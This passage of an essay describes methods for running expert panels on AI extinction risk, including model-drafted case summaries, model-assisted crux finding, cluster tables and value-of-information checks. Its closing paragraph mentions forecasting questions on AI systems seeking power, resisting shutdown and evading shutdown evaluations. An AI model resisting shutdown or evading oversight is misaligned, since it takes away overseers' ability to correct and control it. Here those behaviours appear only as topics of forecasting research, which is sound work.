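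Next, the model drafts the best case for each camp, using only its members' rationales. After panellists have approved their own entries, the facilitator can test the whole draft with a version of the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test. Judges read four statements of the concerned case, three by concerned panellists and one by the model, and try to pick out the model's. All four should be similar in length and style, so that the judges have to rely on the arguments.

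If 20 judges guessed, about five would be right on average, and ten or more would be right only about one time in seventy. Opponents should take the test because the draft is meant to inform them. Members of the camp should take it too, because an opponent may accept a caricature that a member would recognise at once. A draft that passes may still be incomplete, so the facilitator should also ask members what is missing.

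The 2023 project had no blind test of this kind. Its organisers judged the summaries themselves by comparing them with each side's own summaries. Some participants thought the other group had misunderstood them.

### Finding cruxes with a model

The evidence suggests that asking a model to find cruxes works badly. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models write many forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. They also asked models to predict the disagreements between the forecasts, then compared these predictions with the actual disagreements.

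For the basketball games, the predicted cruxes were mostly about different things from the actual ones. For one game, a model listed free-throw performance as possibly decisive, while one of the real disagreements was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. To compare the lists, the researchers mixed predicted and actual cruxes and grouped those with the same meaning. Only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

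Reading a single forecast gave better results but still missed many cruxes. Comparing forecasts in pairs worked best, though the researchers also used this method as the standard for judging the others. They mainly used small models, and they studied disagreements among a model's own forecasts rather than among people. Still, a facilitator can have a model compare the panel's rationales in pairs and list the factual questions on which they differ. A panel of 30 has 435 pairs, which is far too many for most human facilitators but easy for a model.

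In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find cruxes that matter. Eight models each proposed one crux for each of 293 prediction-market questions, and the researchers measured how much the market price moved when the crux was settled. Reber and colleagues report a best score of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments picked at random. These scores are equivalent to price moves from 50 to about 57 per cent and from 50 to about 55 per cent. More capable models did better, so newer ones may find stronger cruxes, but no market can test their suggestions about human extinction.

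The panel therefore has to test the candidate cruxes itself. For each one, panellists estimate the chance that it will happen, and the larger risk if it does and if it doesn't. The facilitator should record each panellist's overall estimate at the same time, because participants in 2023 sometimes changed theirs from one crux to the next.

### Publishing the map

In this example, the single crux is whether AI companies automate their research without outside checks. The invented panel's published result might look like this, with invented medians in per cent.

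| | Lower cluster | Higher cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Range of estimates | 0.1 to 1 | 10 to 40 |
| Median | 0.2 | 22.5 |
| Chance that there will be no outside checks | 40 | 75 |
| Risk without checks | 0.35 | 28 |
| Risk with checks | 0.1 | 6 |

The facilitator can use these figures to see how much of the disagreement is about checks. If the higher cluster accepted the lower cluster's 40 per cent, its estimate would be 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 6 = 14.8 per cent, and the gap would fall from 22.3 to 14.6 points. If the lower cluster accepted the higher cluster's 75 per cent instead, the gap would barely change. So different expectations about checks explain at most about a third of the gap, and the rest comes from different views of how dangerous the technology is.

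### When a decision-maker wants one number

A minister can often make a decision without the single number they might reasonably want. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost if the risk exceeds 0.05 per cent. All nine panellists put the risk higher than that, so the minister can act without knowing who is right. One sceptic in the 2023 project similarly argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying is 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

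If the precaution is worthwhile only above 5 per cent, the clusters disagree about what to do. The panel's median of 1 per cent is below that threshold and its mean of 10.8 per cent is above it, so a facilitator who published only one of these figures would in effect have made the decision. A minister who has the map can choose how much weight to give each cluster. Equal weights, for example, give an estimate of about 11 per cent. Turoff likewise thought that one accountable person should make the decision, with the panel supplying the options and the evidence.

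### Whether clusters harden camps

Publishing clusters could encourage panellists to defend their group, because someone who learns that they belong to "the sceptics" has a new reason not to change their mind. This is a serious worry on AI risk, where both sides in 2023 gave most weight to the opinions of people like themselves.

Clustering experts by their reasons may do less harm than clustering them by their overall estimates, because it can group people from different camps together. The 2023 participants considered whether explosive economic growth by 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely. Ten thought it would, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority expecting lower risk. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of danger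 to come. Clustering participants by their answers to this question would put some sceptics and some concerned participants in the same group.

The facilitator can also name clusters after claims instead of people, and withhold the clusters until panellists have given their final answers. To measure how seeing clusters affects panellists, the facilitator could show clusters to half the panel and unlabelled individual answers to the other half, then compare how much each half revises its estimates.

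### Cruxes that nobody holds

A model may also suggest a crux that seems to explain the dispute but matters to nobody in it, and checking whether the crux is plausible is a poor safeguard. In 2023, six of the proposed cruxes had no value of information for the median member of either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by 4 per cent a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Both are common topics in public debate, so a model trained on that debate might well suggest them.

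To guard against this, the facilitator can require every crux to cite at least two rationales that give different answers to it. The conditional forecasts provide a second check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the project's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who put the risk of extinction at 3 per cent. Eve put the chance of a set of severe cyberattacks involving AI at 15 per cent, but would still have put the risk of extinction at 3 per cent if they happened, so the question had no value as a crux for Eve, however relevant it sounded.

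A score of zero may also reflect poor wording. Participants in both groups thought it important whether AI systems would seek power or resist shutdown. But a question about four peer-reviewed examples of this behaviour scored zero, partly because some participants thought the examples would be easy to produce, while the question about whether evaluators would find that AI could evade shutdown became the project's best crux. Before dropping a crux that several panellists raised, a facilitator should ask them to reword it and then test it again.
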